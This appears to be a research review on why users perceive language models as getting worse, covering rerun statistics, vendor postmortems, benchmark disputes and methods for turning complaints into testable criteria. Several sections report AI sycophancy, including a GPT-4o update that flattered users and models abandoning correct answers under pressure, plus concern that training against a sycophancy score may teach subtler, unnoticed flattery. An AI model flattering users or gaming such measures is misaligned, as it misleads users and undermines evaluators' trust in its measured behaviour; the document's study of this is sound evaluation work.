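If a model succeeds on 90% of runs and a user tries a prompt twice, the user will see two successes 81% of the time, one success and one failure 18% of the time, and two failures 1% of the time. A user who sees one success and one failure may conclude that the model works half the time. Two successes are also weak evidence of reliability, since a model that succeeds on 70% of runs would produce them 49% of the time.

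With enough users, even rare runs of failures will show up in public complaints. If a million people each try this model three times, about 1,000 will see three failures in a row. Those users have an understandable reason to call the model broken, even though its reliability hasn't changed.

Users can reasonably react more strongly to a failure than to a success. If a user doesn't know whether a model's success rate is 90% or 70%, they learn more from a failure, which is three times as likely at the lower rate (0.3 ÷ 0.1), than from a success, which is only about 1.3 times as likely at the higher rate (0.9 ÷ 0.7).

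### How people generalise from one reply

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing one reply from a language model changes what people expect of its other replies. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

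Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so Vafa and colleagues weighted the survey towards pairs that seemed more likely to change them. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would revise an estimate. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

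That would be sensible with a person, but a language model can fail at easy tasks and still do hard ones. Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the study, solved a problem about tracking football players as they swapped positions, then failed an almost identical one.

Such mistaken expectations can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. If users ask the first model only arithmetic questions, all its answers will be right, but if they trust the second with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

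To look for this effect in eight real models, now far out of date, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the chance of success that a person expects, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is above α ÷ (1 + α). With α = 9, for example, the threshold is 90%.

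With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at a 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at a 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences. But at the 99% threshold all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392, and the expectations came from the trained predictor rather than from people using these models.

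At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. A score of 0.38 implies they would have given those answers about a 62% chance of being right. People were therefore predicted to be overconfident about all eight models, and hardly more overconfident about GPT-4 than about the others.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux showing that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for language models too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that beliefs about an AI system carry over from one task to the next, as if users formed a single impression of it. A bad travel plan from a chatbot could therefore put someone off using it to correct grammar, even if it does that well.

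### Confident wording and prior expectations

Confident wording can hide a model's failures from users. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models, like people, are on average more confident than they are accurate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too much on confidently worded answers in several languages. A user who doesn't check such an answer may count it as a success even when it is wrong.

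*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites two studies in which people misjudged reliability. In one, unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. In the other, a 2015 experiment, people turned against a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they saw it outperform a human. People may trust a model too much when they miss its mistakes and too little when they notice them.

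*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of chatbots reflected what they had expected more than how well the chatbots performed. Praise or complaints that people read before using a chatbot could therefore affect how they rate it.

### Complaints caused by real faults

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's replies had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in how it ran the models:

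- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August it affected more, reaching 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, an error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A fault in the software that selects each token sometimes excluded the most probable one.

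About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a series of poor replies while others noticed nothing. Anthropic found the resulting reports confusing and contradictory.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault was also too rare to change an average much. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the success rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 56 benchmark runs before the change and 56 after it, if scores varied between runs as much as they did for the coding models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Anthropic also wasn't continuously evaluating quality on the systems that served the public.

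The faults were real, but they don't necessarily explain every complaint. If 10% of replies had always disappointed users, a fault that spoiled another 0.8% would cause only about one in 14 disappointments. Many of the people who complained in early August may have happened to get bad replies that the faults didn't cause.

Some users suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude to save computing power. Anthropic says it has never reduced quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders can't easily check. But it had little reason to invent the faults it admitted, and it says users' specific reports helped it find them.

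### An apparent decline caused partly by scoring

In 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this by comparing the March and June versions of the model. The table shows the paper's results for mathematics and programming, including those added in a later revision.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
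|---|---|---|
| Identifying primes, using only prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Identifying primes, using equal numbers of primes and composites | 84% | 51% |
| Code that ran and passed its tests as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

The first version of the paper used 500 prime numbers and no composites (numbers divisible by a number other than 1 and themselves), so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on 500 composites. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

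The revised results only partly support this conclusion. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84% means it also got about 70% of the composites right, so it can't have been guessing "prime" every time. The revised test may have included composites with small factors, such as even numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. The June version's score of 51% does fit with answering "composite" almost every time.

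For programming, the original scoring penalised the June version for a change in format. That version put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed when a program submitted it exactly as returned. With the extra text removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version, though that gain could be due to chance.

Scoring doesn't explain all the changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 not to apologise or mention being an AI when it answered sensitive questions. It complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. In the test on primes, the June version also stopped showing its reasoning, despite being told to work step by step.

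Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from how it behaves when given a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but acknowledged that a change in behaviour can disrupt a user's work just as badly. Someone whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically had good reason to say the model had got worse, while someone who copied the code out of a chat window might have found it better.

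Some people suggested that GPT-4 seemed worse because users notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. The study couldn't test that explanation, because it compared versions of the model and did not ask users about their impressions.

### Later disputes over Claude Code and Codex

In spring 2026, users again complained about Claude, this time mostly about the programming tool Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported a "perceived decline" on 14 April, before the cause was public. Later that month, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic identified three changes to the product:

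- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, and reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude then seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its messages very short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

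As in 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. A broader set later found that the instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop. None of the changes affected the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Outside tests through the API would therefore have missed a real decline that someone using Claude Code might have noticed.

Weak evidence of a decline circulated at the same time. The news site BeInCrypto reported a claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" (deliberately weakened), because its accuracy on a benchmark called BridgeBench had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. But the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that scores on the six shared tasks had barely changed, from 87.6% to 85.4%. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model had declined.

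An investigation by a model's developer can also be inconclusive. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) looked into complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found several small causes but no single large one. The small causes included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a fault that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun connecting more tools to Codex, which can make it perform less well, so some people may have seen worse results because they were using it differently.

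OpenAI's investigation missed at least one problem. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch traced a fault to a security step that OpenAI had added to the program's start-up in a version released on 1 October 2025. The user reported the fault with benchmarks in January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings.

### Telling a decline from a changed impression

The most direct test is to run the same prompts before and after the suspected change. An early example is *ChatLog* (2023), which collected ChatGPT's replies to the same questions from 21 benchmarks every month or every day. Users can do the same with prompts from their own work, but a small set will reveal only large changes. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs before the change and 200 after, for example 50 prompts run four times each.

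The choice of prompts can also make a model seem to get worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on every prompt, and a user saves only the prompts that worked on the first try, so the saved results show 100% success. When the user runs those prompts again a month later, about 80% will succeed, which looks like a 20-point drop. The user can avoid this by choosing the prompts before seeing any replies and keeping the failures.

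The tester also needs to know how much replies vary when the model has not changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance can't explain most of the change.

The model named on the screen isn't always the one that replied. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's apps sent some requests for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the reply, so testers had to search for it. A useful test record includes the exact model version, the settings and the product. If results get worse in the product but not through the API, the cause is probably in the product.

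Without such a record, even a detailed complaint is hard to check. *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that in about September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol suddenly began answering complex requests extremely quickly, apparently skipping deeper reasoning. Saved response times could confirm the change in speed, but checking whether quality fell would require comparing answers from before and after the change.

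For qualities that a program can't score, the user can compare old and new replies without knowing which is which, so that believing the model has got worse doesn't affect the choice. Someone else should shuffle the replies and remove dates and other clues. If the user prefers the older reply in 15 of 20 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin gives 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time. The user may still be responding to length or formatting.

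Developers who track complaints also need to know how many requests succeeded. If weekly complaints rise from 500 to 1,000 while requests rise from 50,000 to 100,000, the complaint rate is still 1%. Even the rate can mislead, because news of a decline may prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

### Measuring perception itself

Researchers can measure perceived reliability by asking for a rating, asking for a prediction or observing what people do with a reply.

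| Measure | What the user does | What it captures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Rates the model's reliability from 1 to 7 | A general impression | Prior expectations, tone and recent failures |
| Prediction | Estimates the chance that the model will succeed at a particular task | A belief that the result can test | How well the user expresses beliefs as percentages |
| Unchecked use | Chooses whether to use a reply without checking it | Trust that affects behaviour | The cost of a mistake and the effort of checking |

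Ratings are quick to collect, but a score of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* asked people matching questions before and after they tried to reproduce an image with a chatbot. They first rated their confidence that they would succeed, then how well they thought they had done. Comparing the two ratings shows how their impressions changed with experience. Checking whether those impressions were accurate also requires measuring how closely their images matched the original.

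Researchers can compare users' predictions directly with the model's results. If a user predicts an average 95% chance of success and the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks, the user is overconfident by 25 points. But a user can get the average right without knowing where the model fails. Suppose a model always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two others. One user predicts 80% for every task. Another predicts 95% for the eight and 20% for the two. Both average 80%, the model's actual success rate, but only the second user knows which tasks to avoid.

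The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the prediction and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The first user scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.01. If the model instead had an 80% chance of success on every task, nobody could expect to score better than 0.16. The score therefore depends on how predictable the model is as well as on how well the user understands it.

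Whether people check a reply before using it reflects both how much they trust it and how much a mistake would matter. A check, like a clarifying question, is worth the time only if a mistake would be serious enough. Suppose a user believes the model is right 90% of the time on each of two tasks. They should do a reliable two-minute check on the task where a mistake would waste 30 minutes, but can skip it on the task where a mistake would waste only ten.

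People's behaviour can also reveal misplaced trust that a satisfaction rating would miss, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues on clarifying questions. To detect such trust, researchers have to include some replies they know to be wrong and count how many people use them.

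## Turning a complaint into a testable criterion

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update, which had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
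| Hands-on testing by staff experts, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks" | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

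The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. Such trials measure success with the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

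With hindsight, the testers who felt uneasy were right. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so this case doesn't show how reliable such impressions are.

A complaint that a reply "felt slightly off" gives a developer nothing to measure. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained more specifically of "absurd, unearned praise". A tester could check for this by giving the model good and bad essays and seeing whether it praises both.

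OpenAI later added tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, the fast model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) added more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. By the time of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

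### Six steps from complaint to criterion

"It kept insisting" is a typical complaint about friction. Suppose it came from a user who asked for plain paragraphs and kept getting bulleted lists. A tester can turn it into a criterion in six steps:

1. Quote the complaint and record what led to it, since the model may have been right to insist.
2. Name the quality. The first list may have been a simple mistake, but returning to lists after a correction is friction.
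3. State what an observer would see. Here, a reply sent after the correction contains a bulleted or numbered list, a heading or a table.
4. Build cases that should pass and cases that should fail, including some in which the model ought to resist.
5. Fix the scoring rule before seeing any model's results.
6. Check the rule's verdicts against people's.

The tester begins the test conversation by asking for advice on choosing a bicycle, written in plain paragraphs. The tester then supplies a prepared first reply that contains a bulleted list, and asks again for plain paragraphs. The prepared reply ensures that even a model that would have complied at once faces a correction. One drawback is that the model has to respond to a mistake it didn't make, so it is worth trying some natural conversations too.

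The user then makes five more requests that tempt a model to write a list, such as what to pack for a cycling trip. The conversation passes only if all five replies are in plain paragraphs. A model with an independent 95% chance of complying in each reply would pass only 77% of conversations (0.95^5), so the tester should also report the share of individual replies that comply.

### A control in which the model should not give in

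A model could pass this test by always giving in, so the tester also needs conversations in which the user insists on something false. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. The presenter, Mikah Sargent, asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia in a fresh chat that did not use his saved preferences. It correctly answered Canberra. Sargent then asked whether it was sure, said he was pretty sure the answer was Sydney, and finally said he was getting frustrated and wanted the model to admit he was right.

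The tester can turn this into a control by passing the model only if it still answers Canberra after the third push. One push may not be enough. Tianyu Jiang, a researcher quoted by TWiT.tv, found that models rejected an absurd claim at first but gave in after a few turns. Companies have since made substantial changes to address sycophancy, so newer models may hold out longer.

The table applies both rules to some invented transcripts.

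| Transcript | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting 1 | Writes plain paragraphs in all five replies | Pass |
| Formatting 2 | Writes plain paragraphs twice, then goes back to bullet points | Fail |
| Formatting 3 | Apologises for each list and then writes another | Fail |
| Formatting 4 | Writes paragraphs that begin "First", "Second" and "Third" | Pass |
| Formatting 5 | Answers every request with one vague sentence | Pass |
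| Control 1 | Names Canberra after all three pushes | Pass |
| Control 2 | Names Canberra twice, then agrees that it is Sydney | Fail |
| Control 3 | Declines to argue after the third push | Fail |

The replies in Formatting 5 are useless but contain no lists, so the tester has to check separately whether they answer the questions. Formatting 4 is a borderline case because some users would call it a list in disguise, so the tester has to decide in advance how to treat it.

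Suppose the tester then runs 20 conversations of each kind with three models.

| Model | Keeps to the correction | Holds its ground |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| C | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Model B would come first on the formatting test alone, although it usually abandons a correct answer under pressure. Averaging the two results could hide a serious weakness in one of them. Requiring at least 16 passes on each test avoids this, and only Model A meets that standard. The threshold is still imprecise with so few conversations, because a model with a true pass rate of 70% would reach 16 of 20 about 24% of the time.

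### Checking the rule against people

The last step shows whether the rule fails the conversations that bother people. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen that compares automatic rules with a person's grades using two measures:

- Coverage is the share of replies the person considers bad that the rule also fails.
- The false failure rate is the share of replies the person considers good that the rule fails.

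EvalGen generates several candidate rules for each criterion. Among those with a false failure rate of 20% or less, it picks the one with the highest coverage.

Suppose people read 40 of the formatting conversations and say the model resisted the user in 12. The rule marks 10 of those 12 as failures, a coverage of 83%. It also marks 7 of the other 28 as failures, a false failure rate of 25%, which is too high by EvalGen's standard. The tester reads these seven and finds that five contain only a numbered recipe, which readers didn't mind.

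The tester could allow one list per conversation, but might then miss some real resistance. Replacing the recipe request with another question is better. Either way, the tester should check the revised test on new conversations, because the changes were designed to fit the old ones.

People aren't always right when they disagree with an automatic grader. OpenAI compared an LLM judge of factual errors with human graders and found 75% agreement. When its researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. Some of the practitioners who tried EvalGen likewise said they couldn't assess criteria such as word count as well as a program could. For the formatting test, a program can check whether a reply contains a list better than people can, but only people can say whether the conversation felt like a struggle.

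Agreement among several LLM judges would not show that people would agree with them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that LLM judges can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement.

### Criteria for six qualities

The same steps produce different kinds of tests for different complaints. The table suggests one criterion for each of six qualities.

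| Quality | What to observe | Score | Main way the score misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Whether the next five replies follow a correction | Share of conversations in which all five do | A model that gives in to everything does well, unless there is a control |
| Ambiguity handling | What the model does with a vague request and a clear version of it | Share of pairs in which it asks, states its assumption or covers each reading of the vague one, and simply answers the clear one | It ignores how much time a wrong guess or a question would cost the user |
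| Rerun variance | Whether ten runs of the same prompt succeed | Share of prompts with both successes and failures | A model that fails every time looks perfectly steady |
| Prompt sensitivity | Success on several wordings with the same meaning, each run many times | Variation between wordings beyond what reruns would produce | A wording that changes the meaning, or a rigid answer checker, looks like sensitivity |
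| Clarity | Whether a specified kind of reader can answer questions about the reply after one reading | Share of questions answered correctly | Readers who already know the subject do well whatever the reply is like |
| Workflow fit | Whether the reply works in the user's own document or program | Share of replies usable without edits | Some edits reflect taste, and one small edit may take an hour to work out |

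None of these scores covers everything users mean by the quality. The clarity test, for example, would pass an understandable but tedious reply.

### When standards change during grading

The steps above require the tester to state the criterion before grading anything, but people often work out what they want as they read. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen. Most worked on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

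Two participants had the criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they marked a reply as bad if even one entity was not. After seeing how much the replies varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted criteria in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad replies. One participant twice graded a reply as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

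Reading replies can also reveal that two people mean different things by the same words. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One did not want the name "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same rule, which looked for the symbol, so it matched only the second person's grades. The participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the automatic rules matched their grades.

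This was a small study of one task, using GPT-4, but the difficulty it describes doesn't depend on the model. Suppose 8 of 20 replies contain only proper nouns and another 7 contain mostly proper nouns. Changing the criterion from "all" to "most" raises the score from 40% to 75%, though the replies are the same. A tester who revises a criterion should therefore regrade the old replies before comparing them with new ones.

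A grader's standards can also shift between sessions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) asked people to rate research ideas in two waves, with some ideas repeated in both. If someone rates the repeated ideas 0.6 points lower the second time, the study adds 0.6 to that person's other ratings from the second wave. A tester can make the same correction by mixing a few old transcripts into each new batch.

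A fixed rule can become less suitable as people use a model in new ways. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift, meaning that a fixed LLM judge agrees less with the intended human standard as the cases change. In the formatting test, a rule against bullet points might work well for advice about bicycles but wrongly fail replies that quote a user's own list.

Later work has tried to build drift into the process. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that a useful rubric, a written guide to what earns each mark, should come from the replies themselves. Its tool, Attune, looks for features that replies with the same score share and that set them apart from replies with other scores. The designer in the first section, who entered marks in a spreadsheet, could compare replies that earned a seven with those that earned a six. If the sevens all used expressions typical of the character, the designer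 could write that down as a rule. Together, the rules must also account for every reply, which gets harder as the replies become more varied.

*LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that people who use LLM judges document what they want to evaluate, their criteria, the limits of those criteria and how they validated any new ones. Dating these records would make it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the criteria.

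### Turning coding preferences into automatic checks

The largest attempt to make part of a vibe test checkable concerns code. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, a paper first published as *Vibe Checker*, proposed that people judge code partly by whether it follows instructions that have nothing to do with whether it works. (It is unrelated to VibeCheck, the program that searches for differences between two chatbots.)

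Zhong and colleagues began with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a program that checks the style of Python code, and added some instructions about explanations outside the code. They merged overlapping rules and removed those that were too specialised. They also removed an instruction if Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it more than 90% of the time without solving fewer problems. This left 30 instructions, each with a program that returns a pass or a fail. For example:

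- Keep every line to at most 79 characters.
- Use at most two branches in each function. (A branch is a point where the code can take different paths, such as an "if" statement.)
- Write the built-in documentation in a particular format.

Claude 4 Opus then chose five relevant and compatible instructions for each of 2,195 programming problems. Zhong and colleagues tested 31 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in two settings. In one, the model received all the instructions at once. In the other, it wrote a solution and then revised it as the instructions arrived one at a time.

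When a single prompt contained all five instructions, the best model followed every one on 46.75% of everyday programming problems and 40.95% of contest problems. The first result came from Claude 4 Opus, which followed 85.6% of the instructions when each was counted separately. If its failures were independent, it would follow all five about 46% of the time (0.856^5). The 46.75% figure is therefore low mostly because a reply had to follow all five instructions to count.

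The extra instructions also made the code less likely to work. Zhong and colleagues measured this as the relative fall in the share of problems solved:

functional regression = (score without instructions − score with instructions) ÷ score without instructions

For everyday problems with five instructions, scores fell by an average of 5.76% when the instructions were given together and 9.31% when they were given one at a time. These are relative declines. For example, o4 mini's 9.56% drop in the first setting was a fall of five percentage points, from 52.3% to about 47.3%. Claude 4 Opus did slightly better with the instructions than without them.

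Models generally followed more of the instructions when given them one at a time, but were also more likely to break the code. A formatting test like the one above could have the same problem if avoiding lists made a model answer the questions less well.

Some of the fall may come from the tests rather than the models. One instruction is to open files in a newer way, and Zhong and colleagues warn that this can make correct code fail tests written for the old way. Only about 2% of the instructions for everyday problems were of this kind, so they can't explain much of the overall fall.

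Zhong and colleagues tested whether the checks reflect what people like by comparing models' results on them with the models' ratings for coding on Arena, which are based on more than 800,000 votes. They combined the share of instructions followed with the share of problems solved, trying different weights. A mixture matched the ratings better than either score alone. For everyday problems, the best weight for following instructions was 40% by one measure of correlation and 70% by another.

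This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The best mixture can't do worse than either score alone, because the weights tested include 0% and 100%. The weights also depend on how widely each score varies, so they don't show how much of people's preference comes from how well a model follows instructions. The voters had not asked for these 30 things, and more capable models may simply tend both to follow instructions and to win votes.

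The checks also leave out much of what people notice. Zhong and colleagues say the checks can't assess qualities such as maintainability or elegance, and they tested only single functions in Python. Itzhak and colleagues similarly criticise the method for omitting softer qualities that a program can't check. For example, a program can confirm that documentation has the right format, but not that it helps readers.

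The instructions came from a catalogue of style rules rather than from users' complaints. The filter also removed most instructions that models already followed easily, so the results are better evidence of how models handle difficult instructions than of how often they ignore ordinary ones.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A score labelled "friction" or "instruction following" is useful only if it measures that quality, a property researchers call construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% included evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty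 to compare results. The review excluded tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference, so it doesn't show whether those are better.

The formatting test falls short of several of their recommendations. One is to measure only the intended quality, but a model may fail this test because it is poor at writing plain paragraphs even when nobody has corrected it. The tester can check for this by asking the same five questions in separate conversations, each with a request for plain paragraphs. If a model complies in 60% of those replies and 58% of the replies after a correction, the problem is probably a general weakness in formatting rather than resistance to correction.

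Another recommendation is to state what the test leaves out. Friction also includes wrongful refusals and dropping an assigned role, so "keeps to a formatting correction" would be a more accurate name for this test than "friction".

The control is also narrow because it tests a matter of fact, the capital of Australia. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that models tended to be more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. A model might keep insisting that the capital is Canberra and still tell a user that a friend was entirely to blame for an argument. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

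A test can also measure a quality well overall but fail to distinguish between its varieties. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two LLM judges read 5,000 replies, some showing one of three kinds of sycophancy. Their sycophancy scores had a correlation of 0.95. But when they chose among five labels, each was right about 58% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini recognised one kind in 18.7% of cases. These judges could support a claim that one model is more sycophantic than another, but not about which kind of sycophancy is more common.

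Combining several qualities into one score raises a similar problem. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes treating prompt sensitivity and losing track in long conversations as parts of a single trait, "instability". This would help if models with one weakness usually have the other. Otherwise, a model that struggles with typos and one that forgets earlier messages could get the same score, and users would not know which problem to expect. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a quality separately, though they accept that a combination can help when no single measure is adequate.

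### Fixed tests and what they miss

Wiltberger (2025), in *Stop “vibe testing” your LLMs. It's time for real evals*, describes a developer who changes a prompt, runs it a few times and feels that the output has improved. That feeling may be wrong because replies vary between runs. Wiltberger recommends testing every version on the same data with criteria chosen for the product, such as being "helpful but not overly chatty". The article promotes a Google tool for doing this, but its argument about chance is sound.

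The GPT-4o update shows the limits of this approach. OpenAI already had fixed evaluations and a user trial, but neither measured the quality that had changed. Adding more prompts to those evaluations would have made the results more precise, but they still would not have measured that quality. OpenAI concluded that it should give hands-on testing more weight and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good.

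A criterion can also lose its value once developers train models to meet it. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 with a sycophancy score and also used such a score as a reward during training. Zhong and colleagues likewise suggest using their automatic checks for training. Bean and colleagues warn that repeated efforts to improve on a widely used benchmark can produce methods that suit the benchmark rather than the ability it is meant to measure.

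The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training a model against measured sycophancy may teach it to flatter in ways users don't notice. According to the post, replacing obvious flattery with subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term but more dangerous in the long run.

OpenAI's results neither confirm nor rule this out. The sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell by 64% from GPT-4o to GPT-5's fast model, and sycophancy in real conversations fell by a similar amount, so the improvement wasn't limited to the test prompts. But if OpenAI identified sycophancy in much the same way in both measurements and in training, all three could miss the same subtle forms. A more convincing check would use people, or a separately designed judge, to look for kinds of flattery that the training score didn't cover.

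Fixed tests are better for checking whether a known problem has returned, while informal testing can reveal problems nobody has thought to measure. Developers can use new complaints to find gaps in their tests. Suppose users send in 30 justified complaints about a model, each with the conversation that caused it. If the model's replies in 24 of those conversations fail the existing criteria, the other six may need new criteria. The April 2025 complaints about GPT-4o's unearned praise would have been among the six.

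## An experiment with personalised prompts and judges

Fixed tests use the same prompts and criteria for every user. For coding tasks, Itzhak and colleagues built a software pipeline that adapts both to a particular user. They used it to test whether personalising a comparison changes which model wins.

The pipeline has three steps:

1. **Describe the user.** A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile, which records how the user would phrase requests and how much each quality of a reply matters.
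2. **Rewrite the prompts.** A language model proposes changes to a benchmark prompt that would suit the profile, such as asking for a concise answer. The pipeline picks a combination of changes, and the language model writes them into the prompt in the user's voice. A further check asks whether a correct solution to the new prompt would also solve the original.
3. **Compare two models.** Both models answer the prompt, and LLM judges pick the better reply on each quality from that user's point of view.

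Each judge sees every pair of replies twice, in opposite orders. If its two verdicts conflict, the pipeline uses the one in which the judge was more confident. To choose an overall winner, the pipeline first runs the benchmark's tests on the code. If only one model's code passes, that model wins. Otherwise the pipeline adds up the user's weights for the qualities on which each model did better.

### One problem rewritten for two users

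The original prompt for the one-bit problem has 18 words: "Write a python function to check whether the two numbers differ at one bit ..." GPT-5.1 rewrote it for a beginner and an advanced developer.

| | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 180 words | About 80 words |
| Setting | An introductory statistics course | A production service |
| Code | A plain function, readable rather than fast | A reliable helper for performance-sensitive code |
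| Explanation | A paragraph before each block of code, then a recap, experiments and a reflection | A very brief note on the idea and the time and memory it needs |

Both users need a function that returns True for 13 and 9, so the benchmark's tests still apply.

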